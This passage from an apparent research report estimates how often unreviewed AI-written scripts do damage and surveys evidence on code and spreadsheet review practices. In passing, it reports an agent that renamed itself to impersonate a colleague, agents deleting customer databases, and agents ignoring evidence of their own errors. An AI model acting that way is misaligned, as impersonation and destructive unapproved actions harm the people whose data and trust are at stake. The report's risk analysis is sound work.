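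Like the list of public spreadsheet failures, these cases can't show how often failures happen, because nobody knows how many commands agents ran without incident in the same period. Cyera's 188 cases are 2.6% of the reports it collected, which is not a failure rate.

The number of failures is also uncertain. Incidents that involve AI probably receive more attention than similar ones that don't. The two Railway customers who lost a volume in April 2026 lost it through the same command, but the case in which an agent had written an apology made international news, while the other resulted in a short support thread. Press reports alone would suggest that agents delete databases far more often than people do.

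Other incidents never become public. Companies have little reason to announce that an agent deleted their data, especially if they recovered it the same afternoon, and those that do report a loss may not mention the agent. The people who asked Railway for help with the Prisma command may have been using an agent. A silent mistake like the one in the billing migration might not appear in any collection of incidents, because the company could mistake the missing revenue for a fall in sales.

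## A worked estimate of the damage rate without review

Separate measurements of errors and their effects allow a rough estimate of how often unreviewed changes do damage, a rate that incident reports cannot show. The estimate is a wide range because one of its inputs is a guess.

### The formula and a worked case

The estimate uses four numbers:

- *n* is the number of independent steps in the change, such as commands or lines that could each be wrong.
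- *e* is the chance that a step contains an error.
- *a* is the share of errors that have any effect.
- *c* is the share of those errors that do damage.

A single step does damage with probability *e* × *a* × *c*. Putting this in place of *e* in the earlier formula for at least one error gives

chance of damage per change = 1 − (1 − *e* × *a* × *c*)ⁿ

The example is a script of 20 steps with an error rate of 2%, the low end of the range from the laboratory and industrial data. The value of *a* is 0.6, because 70 of the 117 confirmed errors in working spreadsheets changed a number. The value of *c*, 0.1, is an assumption, and no good measurement of it exists.

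| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one error | 1 − 0.98²⁰ | 33% |
| At least one error with an effect | 1 − 0.988²⁰ | 21% |
| Damage | 1 − 0.9988²⁰ | 2.4% |
| Damage from at least one of 100 such changes | 1 − 0.9988²⁰⁰⁰ | 91% |

The chance that the first 20 scripts all run without damage is 62%, so a team can easily get into the habit of running scripts unread before one causes damage.

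Counting the steps takes some judgement. A line that someone copies twenty times is one step, because the author made one decision. An agent can take far more actions than it has opportunities to do damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

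### How much the assumptions matter

In the next table, the script still has 20 steps and *a* is still 0.6, but the other two numbers vary. An error rate of 0.2% is typical of professional code after testing, and 4% is close to the average in laboratory studies of spreadsheets.

| Error rate per step | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
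| 2% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 21% |

The results run from about one change in 4,000 to one in five. Part of this range reflects real differences between systems. A value of 0.01 might suit a script that prepares a report few people read, while 0.5 or more might suit one that charges customers' cards.

The value of *a* matters less, because it cannot exceed 1. Even if every error had an effect, the worked case would rise only from 2.4% to 3.9%. The value of *a* is probably above 0.6 for code that nobody has used yet.

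### When errors are not independent

The formula is exact only if an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Human reliability analysis, a field that estimates how often people such as nuclear plant operators will fail at a series of tasks, has a standard way of adjusting for this. Its best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. THERP gives each task its own probability of error and raises that probability if the person has just failed at a related task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the five levels of adjustment, where *k* is the normal probability of error:

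| Dependence on the earlier task | Probability of error after a failure | If *k* is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | *k* | 2% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 6.9% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 16% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 51% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

This matters most when one task is supposed to catch errors in another. Suppose a model writes a migration and then a test for it, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04% of cases. If they are highly dependent, that rate is about 1%, or 25 times as high. A model that didn't account for customers with a blank plan in the billing script probably wouldn't account for them in the test either.

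When errors cluster within a single change, the chance of damage falls, but by less than the chance of at least one error. If all 20 steps are right or wrong together, the chance of at least one error falls from 33% to 2%. The chance of damage falls only from 2.4% to 1.4%, because any of the 20 errors in a wrong change could cause damage.

The THERP levels are themselves guesses. According to Yang and Park, the method's handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated the dependence between eight pairs of tasks that students performed on a nuclear plant simulator. The estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with 5% for THERP's "low" level and 50% for its "high" level. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases of a student failing both tasks. Pairs without any such case are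 not included, so typical dependence is probably lower.

AI agents also carry errors forward. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace the original error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it does not show how often agents notice an error and recover.

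Researchers disagree about whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it does, meaning that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute would not depend on how far into the task it was. Ord later concluded that the rate falls as the task goes on. Zhao objects that results pooled across tasks cannot show this. Agents fail early at the hard tasks, so the tasks still running are mostly easy ones, and the average rate would fall even if the rate within each task were constant.

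The dispute hardly affects the damage estimate, because a chance of damage this small is almost proportional to the error rate. If half of all scripts had an error rate of 0.5% and half had 3.5%, the average chance of damage would still be about 2.4%. But it would be 0.6% for the first half and 4.1% for the second, so the average would be a poor guide to any one script.

### Comparison with observed rates

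The estimate of 2.4% is similar to several rates that researchers have observed, but none of those is a damage rate.

| Observed rate | Figure | What it includes besides damage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged AI-written changes with a verified fix | 3.7% | Harmless mistakes | Damage repaired without changing the code |
| Claude Code commits that someone reverted | 1.1% | Changes undone for other reasons | Damage repaired in another way |
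| Failed releases, most professional teams | 5% to 15% | Brief slowdowns that cost nobody anything | Silent damage to data |

These are also rates for changes that had passed each team's own checks. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found came within the first week, but an error like the one in the billing migration could easily stay hidden beyond their 30-day limit.

The release failure rate isn't enough to determine *c*, because the survey behind it didn't cover the size of releases. Suppose that 5% of releases fail, that tested code has errors in 0.2% of steps, and that 60% of those errors have an effect. Then *c* must be about 0.43 if a release has 100 steps, but about 0.04 if it has 1,000.

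### Whether human error rates apply to AI

The 2% figure is a human error rate. According to Panko, people make errors at similar rates when writing, calculating and programming, which might seem a good reason to expect a similar rate from AI models.

Panko attributes the agreement among human error rates to the way the brain works. It gives up some accuracy for speed, and often answers an easier problem than the one it faces. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, about half of people immediately say that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. If human error rates agree because people have similar brains, they are weak evidence about an AI model that works differently. The multipliers for stress are even less likely to apply, although an engineer in an emergency may well leave more out of a request.

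Some errors come from the task, however, and these should affect people and models alike. The best evidence is a repeat of a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, which used radar points to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed an initial set of 200 tests, and the researchers then ran each of those on a million random inputs.

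Most of the faulty programs failed on two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, but a circle as wide as the distance between the outer two is big enough. The human programmers' shared failures had also come mostly from a few geometric calculations. This is only one specification, but it suggests that people and models find some of the same things difficult. A request that leaves out an important fact can mislead either.

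Tests of current models suggest an error rate below 2% when the request is clear. METR's curve implies that the best public models fail about 4% of tasks that take a person half an hour. If a 20-step script takes half an hour, that is 0.2% per step. Naam's figures for work delegated inside OpenAI give a 20% failure rate on 12-minute tasks, which would mean 1.1% per step if the script took 12 minutes. With *c* still at 0.1, the chance of damage would be between 0.2% and 1.3%. These conversions are crude because users would notice some of the failures and throw the code away.

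Longer changes could cancel out the improvement. In the study of infrastructure code by Barrak and colleagues, the typical AI-written change was about four times as long as the typical human-written one. An 80-step change with an error rate of 0.5% per step has the same expected number of errors as a 20-step change with a rate of 2%.

Any figure for AI will also go out of date quickly. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months means time horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year. If errors per step fell in proportion, a 2.4% chance of damage would become 0.24% a year later. Other measures have improved more slowly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years, running each task five times. The newer models were considerably more accurate, but their overall score for behaving consistently and predictably rose only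 slightly. The newest models did break fewer safety rules in a simulated customer-service job.

The share of errors that do damage is probably higher for operational code than for spreadsheets, because people usually read a spreadsheet before acting on it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish a coding assistant, whose output a person approves before it takes effect, from an unattended system, whose output takes effect directly. A 90% success rate may be good enough for the assistant but unacceptable for the unattended system.

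An error rate of 2% is probably too high for a current model given a clear, complete request. It may be about right, or too low, when the request omits something about the live system. Nobody has measured how often requests do this.

### Choosing comparable cases

Any base rate depends on the group of past cases it comes from, called the reference class. The billing migration belongs to many reference classes, including AI-written scripts, scripts of three commands, changes made by people who are not programmers, and commands that delete a column. Each would give a different rate, and there is no rule for picking the correct one. A narrow group resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases.

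Barrak and colleagues estimated that at most 4.5% of AI-written infrastructure changes might delete or replace stored data, but among migrations and removals the share was about a quarter. Using the overall figure for the billing migration would therefore underestimate this risk at least fivefold.

THERP gives each task its own probability and then adjusts it for the circumstances, rather than relying on one broad group. A team can do the same here by taking *e* from tests of the model it uses and setting *c* according to what the script can change and whether anyone could undo the change. For most scripts, the estimate probably depends more on what they can change than on who wrote them.

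### The same error in many systems

Even if AI models make fewer mistakes than people, they may repeat them wherever someone asks for similar code.

In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, at least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115. Programs written by different companies' agents in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

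Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern across 12 models and 224 programming contest problems. They combined programs by majority vote, which corrects an error only if most programs avoid it. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

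Better models may share even more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice would have produced a match 33% of the time. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even those from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on which models and questions the analyst compares.

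Security flaws also recur. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports that many of them reflect a model's general coding habits and reappear in unrelated kinds of application. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for the same three office scripts and had Claude Code review the nine results. Of the 17 types of flaw it listed, 14 appeared in code from at least two of the models. This overlap is informative, but the total of 45 flaws only reflects the limit of five per script that Kahn and Hastings set for the reviewer.

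When scripts share errors, the average amount of damage stays the same, but it comes in fewer, larger incidents. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a script with a 2.4% chance of doing damage. If the scripts fail independently, about 24 companies will have damage, and almost certainly between 10 and 40. If all the companies run identical code on identical systems, there is a 2.4% chance that all 1,000 will have damage and a 97.6% chance that none will. Real systems differ, so the actual pattern is somewhere between these two extremes. But a long period with few incidents is weaker evidence that the code is safe when everyone uses the same few models.

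The 91% chance of at least one damaging change in 100 also depends on the changes being independent. If the 100 changes are ten scripts, each run on ten identical databases, the chance falls to 21%, but a damaging script affects all ten databases.

### Why the average loss misleads

The formula gives the chance of damage but not its cost, which varies enormously. Losses are heavy-tailed when a few rare cases account for much of the total. Suppose that 1,000 damaging changes cost the following amounts:

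| Cost of each | Number | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 900 | $0.9 million |
| $10,000 | 90 | $0.9 million |
| $100,000 | 9 | $0.9 million |
| $10 million | 1 | $10 million |

A damaging change costs $12,700 on average, although nine in ten cost $1,000. A company that makes 1,000 changes a year, each with a 2.4% chance of causing damage, has about 24 damaging changes a year. It has a 79% chance of going ten years without the $10 million loss. If it does, the average cost in its own records would be about $2,700, roughly a fifth of the true average.

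A falling damage rate can mislead for the same reason. A check that prevented all 900 of the cheapest incidents would cut the damage rate by 90% but the total cost by only 7%.

These amounts are invented, but errors in real spreadsheets are similarly uneven. Powell and colleagues list the largest error in each spreadsheet they audited. The ten errors given in dollars add up to about $260 million, and two of them account for 71% of that. These figures are changes in cell values, not money lost. Failures were also uneven across the missile programs. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed and one produced about 56% of all the failures. The average was 387 failures per program and the median was zero.

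Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the 1% of cases in which an otherwise well-behaved agent does catastrophic harm. They point to aviation, where regulators set a separate target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A team deciding which scripts to run without reading them could likewise estimate unrecoverable losses separately. In the invented example, a given change has about a one in 42,000 chance of causing the $10 million loss, but that loss makes up 79% of the expected cost.

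### The measurement that would narrow the range most

Measuring *c*, the share of errors that do damage, would help most. Its plausible values differ by a factor of 50, compared with 20 for the error rate, and there is far less evidence about it. The measurement should also stay useful for longer, because *c* depends largely on the live system, its backups and the people who watch it, while the error rate changes with every new model.

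Companies already run AI-written changes that nobody has read, so researchers could take a random sample afterwards and have experts look for errors. They would then need to spend several months following each error that had an effect and comparing the system's data with independent records, such as payments, to find silent damage. At the rates in the worked case, about 850 changes would contain 200 errors with an effect. If 20 of those did damage, *c* would probably be between 7% and 15%, a twofold range instead of a fiftyfold one. Researchers would need a larger sample to give separate figures for different kinds of system, and a still larger one to learn anything about the rarest and most expensive losses.

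## Review practices that measurably reduced errors in human-written code

A check that finds errors before a change takes effect reduces the errors per change and therefore the chance of damage. Researchers have tested several kinds of check on human-written code and usually report a detection rate, the share of the errors present that a check finds.

Calculating the share of errors that a review catches requires knowing how many errors there were. Many experimenters plant errors in a correct program and count how many the reviewers find. Companies inspecting real code usually count the errors that turn up later, in testing and use. This second method overstates the share caught, because the total omits errors that nobody ever finds.

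*A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) mentions another way to estimate how many errors remain, in which two people read the same code separately. Suppose one finds ten errors, the other finds eight, and five are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's errors. If the second reader also found half of all the errors, there were 16, and the two readers missed three. The true number is higher if both readers tend to overlook the same errors, and experiments suggest that they do.

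### One person reading every formula or line

Panko reports that in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people who read a spreadsheet cell by cell found 60% of the errors on average. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, accountants found slightly more planted errors than business students did. Experienced spreadsheet users finished sooner than inexperienced ones but did not find more errors.

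Detection rates vary widely between errors. In 2004, Anderson asked 65 people, who averaged almost seven years of spreadsheet experience, to look for 15 planted errors. They found 37%. More than half noticed a formula that used the wrong range of cells, but only 6% noticed a faulty lookup formula, which searches a table for a value.

Panko roughly estimates that inspectors find almost no omissions, yet 58% of Anderson's participants noticed an omitted variable, more than noticed any other planted error. The two figures probably describe different kinds of omission. A reader who knows how to calculate a profit can see that a formula lacks the costs, but may have no way of knowing that the company also pays a tax the builder had never heard of. The blank plans in the billing migration were omissions of the second kind.

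Panko's papers give different figures for the share of errors one person finds in a computer program. Panko's 2007 paper on spreadsheet testing cites seven laboratory studies in which people usually found 40% of the errors or fewer. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) gives 40% to 60%, citing only a website. Aurigemma and Panko repeat that higher range in 2010 but cite the 2007 paper, which does not support it. Panko's 2016 review gives 20% to 40%, citing the same seven studies as the 2007 paper. The changes therefore don't seem to come from new experiments, and 20% to 40% is the better-supported range.

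Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, also notes that inspectors' performance varies widely even when they use the same technique. Part of the gap between spreadsheets and programs may arise because experimenters tend to use small spreadsheets with familiar calculations. Someone who understands what a 20-line script is for could do better than the software figures suggest.

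The author of the code can be one of the readers. According to Panko, proofreading research does not support the common belief that people are bad at catching their own mistakes. The exceptions are omissions and misunderstandings of the situation, so a colleague is most useful for catching those.

### Three people reading the same spreadsheet

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students look for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet. They first worked alone, with precautions against rushing, and then inspected it again in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%.

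In discussion, no group found an error that all three members had missed on their own, and one group left out an error that a member had found. Merging the three members' lists would have caught at least as many errors.

Pooling readers' findings helps most with errors that few people notice. If a third of readers notice an error, the chance that at least one of three readers will is 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. If 90% of readers notice it, adding readers can raise the chance of detection by at most 10 percentage points. Panko's groups likewise gained most on the errors that individuals found hardest to detect.

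But pooling has limits, because people overlook the same errors. If every error had been equally easy to find, three students with a 63% detection rate would together have found 95% (1 − 0.37³) instead of 83%. Porter and colleagues describe a larger example, in which nine teams of three graduate students inspected a requirements document (a description of what a program should do) with 99 planted errors. The average team found 35% of them. If the teams' misses had been independent, they would together have found 98%, but they found 78%, in 324 person-hours.

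Groups also did better than individuals in Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment, which Panko summarises. Individuals found 23% of the errors planted in programs, and groups of three found 44%. Even the best group found only 63%.

### Fagan's team inspections

The standard procedure for inspecting software in a team comes from IBM. Fagan described it in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A team normally has four members: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project.

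The designer first explains the program to the others if they don't know it. Each member then studies it alone, mainly to understand it, and looks through lists of common errors and how to spot them. At the meeting, one member goes through the program aloud in their own words, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once. The others interrupt when they see an error. The moderator records its type and severity, and the team moves on without discussing how to fix it. Meetings last no more than two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that.

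The programmer then corrects the errors, and the moderator checks that every correction is complete. If the corrections changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Fagan insisted that managers should never use the results to judge programmers.

The best-known result comes from the insurance company Aetna, where teams of three to five people inspected the design and code of a 4,439-line program. They found 38 errors per thousand lines. Later tests found another eight per thousand, and neither the acceptance test nor six months of use revealed any more. The inspections therefore found 82% of the known errors. The total, 46 errors per thousand lines (4.6 per hundred), is close to the error rates in Panko's industrial data, although it includes design errors.

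About half the errors the Aetna inspections found were logic errors, mostly things the programmers had left out. This is much more encouraging than Panko's estimate for omissions. The designer was in the room and the team had the specifications, so its members knew more about what the program should contain than someone who sees only a finished spreadsheet. The checklists also cover missing items, including whether the program checks every value an input can have. That question might have led somebody to think of the customers with a blank plan.

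Aetna's 82% comes from one program. In an operating system, according to Fagan, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. Panko gives 60% to 80% as the usual range for one round of team inspection.

The time an inspection takes depends heavily on the kind of code. At Fagan's rates for operating systems, four people need about 59 person-hours to prepare and meet for every thousand lines, excluding the time to fix errors. At the speeds recorded at Aetna, they would need about 13. A 20-line script would therefore take 15 to 70 minutes of their combined time, and they would also have to find an hour when all four are free.

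Porter and colleagues report that one release of AT&T's telephone switching software needed about 1,500 inspections, which they estimate lengthened its development from 60 weeks to 70. They argue that published studies often understate such delays and overstate the savings. Some researchers assume that every error an inspection finds would otherwise have reached customers, when later tests would have caught many of them. In a study of more than 100 inspections, about 60% of the issues recorded at the meetings had no effect on how the program ran.

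### Meetings, team size and reading instructions

Teams could skip inspection meetings if reviewers find most errors beforehand, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In 13 design inspections at AT&T, only about 5% of the errors first came up at the meeting. In the later study of more than 100 code inspections there, the average was 33%, with a range of 0% to 80% across meetings.

Porter and others then compared a meeting with a second period of reading alone. The 21 graduate students in this experiment found more new errors, and more errors overall, when they read alone twice. The sample is small, but the result fits Panko's experiment. The 33% may be partly due to the extra time people spent on the code rather than to the discussion.

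Adding people to a review team also seems to matter less than one might think. The AT&T study assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection and found no difference between small and large teams, although two separate pairs found more errors than a single team of four. An IBM study also found no difference between teams of three, four and five. In industrial records collected by Weller, however, teams of four found 2.8 errors per hundred lines and teams of three found 1.8. Those teams presumably inspected different code, and the larger ones may have received code with more errors.

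Specific reading instructions may help more. In another experiment that Porter and colleagues describe, 48 graduate students in teams of three inspected software requirements. Some had no set method, some had a general checklist, and some had a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of error, with a different class for each team member. The teams with these procedures found the most errors. Their members found more errors of their assigned class and no fewer of the other kinds. The general checklist was no better than having no method, so Fagan's lists may have helped because they were based on errors that a company's own programmers had recently made.

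### Reading speed and the size of a change

Advice to read slowly is based on several sets of records in which faster readers found fewer errors. Panko collects these figures:

| Records | Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 |
| | 150 | 1.2 |
| | 200 | 0.6 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 |
| | 450 | 1.5 |
| | 750 | 0.8 |
| Weller | under 200 | 2.8 |
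| | 200 or more | 1.9 |

Nobody knows how many errors the code contained, so these figures are not detection rates. They also don't prove that reading faster causes people to miss errors. A team that finds many errors has to stop and record each one, which slows it down. Readers may also go quickly through simple code that has few errors.

The IBM study is better evidence because all 106 of its inspections covered the same piece of code, so differences in code could not affect the result. Teams that read fewer than 125 lines an hour found significantly more errors. The time spent recording errors could still explain part of the difference, since teams that found more errors would have read more slowly.

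No single limit on inspection speed suits all code. The Aetna teams covered 539 lines an hour in their code inspection meetings, compared with Fagan's figure of 150 for operating systems, and still found most of the known errors.

The most widely quoted advice on how fast to review code, and how much to review at once, comes from a study of Cisco Systems by Smart Bear, a company that sells code review software. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, that 50 Cisco developers had done 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code in ten months. They used Smart Bear's program to review changes online, without meetings. According to a review of Cohen's book in Dr. Dobb's, reviewers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less, and their effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that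 reviewers found far fewer errors per line in changes of more than 200 lines, and advises against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once.

The reported totals are hard to reconcile with that advice. They average 1,280 lines per review, which would take more than four hours at 300 lines an hour. Either a few very large reviews account for most of the lines, or the 3.2 million lines include code that nobody reviewed closely.

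Large changes may also contain more repetitive code, which would lower the errors per line even if reviewers read it just as carefully. AgileConnection's article leaves out the statistical methods and refers readers to the book for them. Conley, a developer, wrote in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the chapter read a bit like a sales pitch. Keeping reviews short is sensible because it agrees with Fagan's two-hour limit and takes little effort, but the exact thresholds are less trustworthy.

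### Software that looks for errors

Checking programs are much cheaper than human readers, but studies disagree about how much they find. In Aurigemma and Panko's comparison, readers found 54 of the 97 errors students had made, while two checking programs flagged almost none. The conditions favoured the programs, because the five people testing them knew where the errors were and were told to count a flag as useful if it might have helped even slightly. They counted only five flags as useful, all reported by the same tester.

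Programs did far better in a 2001 study by Nixon and O'Hara, which tested them on a company's spreadsheet containing 17 planted errors. The best program revealed 84% of the errors and the worst 27%. However, Nixon had planted the errors and also judged most of the results, and a warning is easier to see as helpful when the judge already knows what is wrong.

Anderson's experiment, which tested people and eleven programs on the same planted errors, helps to explain the disagreement. These are some of the results:

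| Planted error | Found by people | Found by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Faulty lookup formula | 6% | 9% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Omitted variable | 58% | 18% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

A program can easily detect a number stored as text, which looks normal to a person, but not a correctly written formula that calculates the wrong thing. A test with many planted errors of the first kind will therefore make programs look good. Among the students' own errors, 84% came from a wrong idea of what to calculate rather than a slip in entering it. Programs may be unable to detect such errors, and people found only 48% of them, compared with 69% of the slips.

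The audit of 50 working spreadsheets by Powell and colleagues had results more favourable to auditing software. Of the errors the auditors found, the map of copied formulas revealed 44%, automatic tests led to 34%, and reading the remaining formulas led to 18%. The auditors ran the software first, so its share includes errors that a reader might have found later. The percentages also leave out any errors that the auditors missed.

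Of the 62,719 flags raised by the automatic tests, 90% pointed to cells without an error, and the tests missed 64% of the cells that had one. Some kinds of flag were much more reliable. When a test flagged a formula for referring to a blank cell, there was a reference error nine times out of ten. A team could keep the few reliable tests and switch off the rest.

False alarms can do harm if people act on them. Panko cites an experiment in which students with a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students without one, because they accepted its wrong suggestions. People can also read too much into silence. For Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing spreadsheets*, eight auditors watched a demonstration of a program that marks risky sheets in colour. One of them said that if a sheet was green, it would be correct. (Five of the eight liked the program's maps and three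 liked its risk warnings, but the study measured opinions, not errors found, and Hermans founded the company that makes the program.)

The maps worked because spreadsheets contain long rows of copied formulas, where an odd one stands out. A short script has few repeated lines, so a map would reveal much less.

### Testing with chosen inputs

Another way to find errors is testing, which means running the code on selected inputs and checking the results. Professional programmers rely on it heavily. Panko cites a study of 84 projects in 27 organisations in which testing took 27% to 34% of development resources.

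Panko doubts that testing suits people who build spreadsheets, because learning to choose inputs well takes weeks of training. People tend to choose cases that confirm their work is right, as the billing employee did with twenty made-up customers who all had a plan. They also need to know the correct result of each test. For a complicated calculation, the only way to get it may be to build a second spreadsheet, which can have its own errors. Powell and colleagues expected changing the inputs to be a good way to find errors, but it was relatively ineffective and often impossible, because they could not tell which numbers were inputs.

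Testers can determine the right answer much more easily when a change should leave some results unchanged. They can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences, much as the isolated check in the auction experiment did.

*Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging* (Ruthruff and Burnett, 2005) describes a spreadsheet program designed to guide users through testing. It puts a red border around every untested formula. When users tick a value they believe is right, the borders of that cell and the cells that feed into it gradually turn blue. When they put a cross on a value that looks wrong, the program shades the cells most likely to be responsible. Users can do this while they build the spreadsheet, and they don't need to know any testing theory.

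The method depends on users judging the values correctly. Ruthruff and Burnett cite one study in which 4.3% of these judgments were wrong, and a later one in which nearly 25% were wrong and the mistakes affected 74% of the participants' attempts to track down errors. A mistaken tick can be worse than none because it makes a faulty formula look tested. Ruthruff and Burnett discuss the obstacles to such tools but give no figure for how many more errors people find with them.

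### Whether more review leads to fewer later failures

Most software teams now review changes online before merging them, much as Cisco's developers did. Cohen's book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* contrasts this practice with Fagan's formal inspections. Finding errors during such reviews doesn't prove that fewer errors reach the live system, which is what matters to a company.

Teams do not choose what to review at random, which can bias comparisons between parts of a program where colleagues reviewed nearly every change and parts where they reviewed few, or between changes that drew a long discussion and changes that drew none. Teams look harder at risky changes, which can make review appear harmful, as it did in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Review can also appear more effective than it is, because a team that reviews everything may also write better tests and hire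 more careful people.

In the Cisco study, when programmers explained their code in writing before a review, their code had fewer errors. This may be because explaining the code helped them notice mistakes, as the Dr. Dobb's review of the book suggests, or because careful programmers are more willing to write explanations.

Comparisons from before and after a change in review practice give slightly stronger evidence of cause. At the computer company Bull, according to Porter and colleagues, the share of faulty corrections fell by half after programmers began to inspect them. Rifkin and Deimel studied an organisation where inspections had reduced the errors found in testing but had not significantly reduced those reported by customers. They suspected that reviewers had learned how to run a meeting but not how to read a program. One of three groups, each with 30 to 35 professionals, then received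 a day and a half of training in reading code. The number of errors reported by its customers fell by 90%, while the other two groups saw no change.

Such a large fall from such a short course is somewhat doubtful, and only one group received the training. But the study has comparison groups and counts errors that reached customers, which few others do. It also suggests that a company can hold all the required reviews and see little benefit. To measure the effect of review itself, a company could randomly choose which low-risk changes get a reviewer and then compare the failures.

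### Recommended practices without a measured benefit

Panko found no evidence for the common claim that the sniff test, a quick look at a spreadsheet's results, substantially lowers error rates or catches the most serious errors. In an experiment by Galletta and colleagues, people who saw only the numbers found as many planted errors as people who could also see the formulas, but they were inspecting the whole spreadsheet for errors, which is far more than a glance at the total.

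Checking only the complicated parts is also common. A long formula is more likely to be wrong than a short one, but Panko points out that spreadsheets contain many more short formulas, so most of the errors are probably in the easy parts. This is a good reason not to rely on such a check to find every error, but the argument is weaker for a script in which one command deletes data and the others only read it, because an error in that command would do far more damage.

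Keeping all of a spreadsheet's input numbers in a separate section, as experts often advise, might add errors. In a small unpublished experiment by Panko, people made more errors when they had to refer to off-screen cells, as a separate section often requires. Panko wrote in 2008 that group inspection was the only remedy that experiments had tested and found fairly effective.

Detection rates can be used to estimate how much a review lowers the chance of damage. In the worked case, an unreviewed 20-step script had a 2.4% chance of doing damage. That chance falls to about 1.7% if one person reads the script and finds 30% of the errors, and to about 0.7% if a team finds 70%. Both reduced figures assume that reviewers correct what they find without adding new errors, and that the errors they miss are no more harmful than the ones they find. The second assumption may be too optimistic, because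 an error that is hard to see in the code may also go unnoticed for longer once the code runs.

| Practice | Detection rate | Cost | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads a whole spreadsheet | About 60% | One reader's time | Good: nine experiments, mostly with planted errors |
| One person reads a whole program | 20% to 40% | 5 to 10 hours per 1,000 lines at the recommended speed | Fair: seven studies, but Panko's summaries of them differ |
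| Three people pool their findings | 83% for a spreadsheet, 44% for a program | Three readers' time | Fair: one experiment for each |
| Fagan's team inspection | 60% to 80% | 13 to 59 person-hours per 1,000 lines, plus delays | Fair: many industrial records, which omit errors nobody found |
| Reading slowly, in short sessions | Unknown, but slower readers find more | More hours per line | Fair for speed, weak for exact limits |
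| Automatic error flags | 0.5% of students' own errors, 27% to 84% of planted ones | Little, apart from false alarms | Conflicting |
| Maps of copied formulas | Unknown, but led to 44% of the errors found in one audit | Little | Weak: one audit, with the map used before reading |
| Guided testing of cells | Not reported by Ruthruff and Burnett | The user's time | Weak: up to a quarter of users' judgments were wrong |
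| Online review of each change | Unknown | About an hour per 300 lines | Weak: the main study comes from a seller of review software |
| Quick look at the results | Unknown | Minutes | None that it lowers error rates |

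## Whether those practices keep up with AI-written changes

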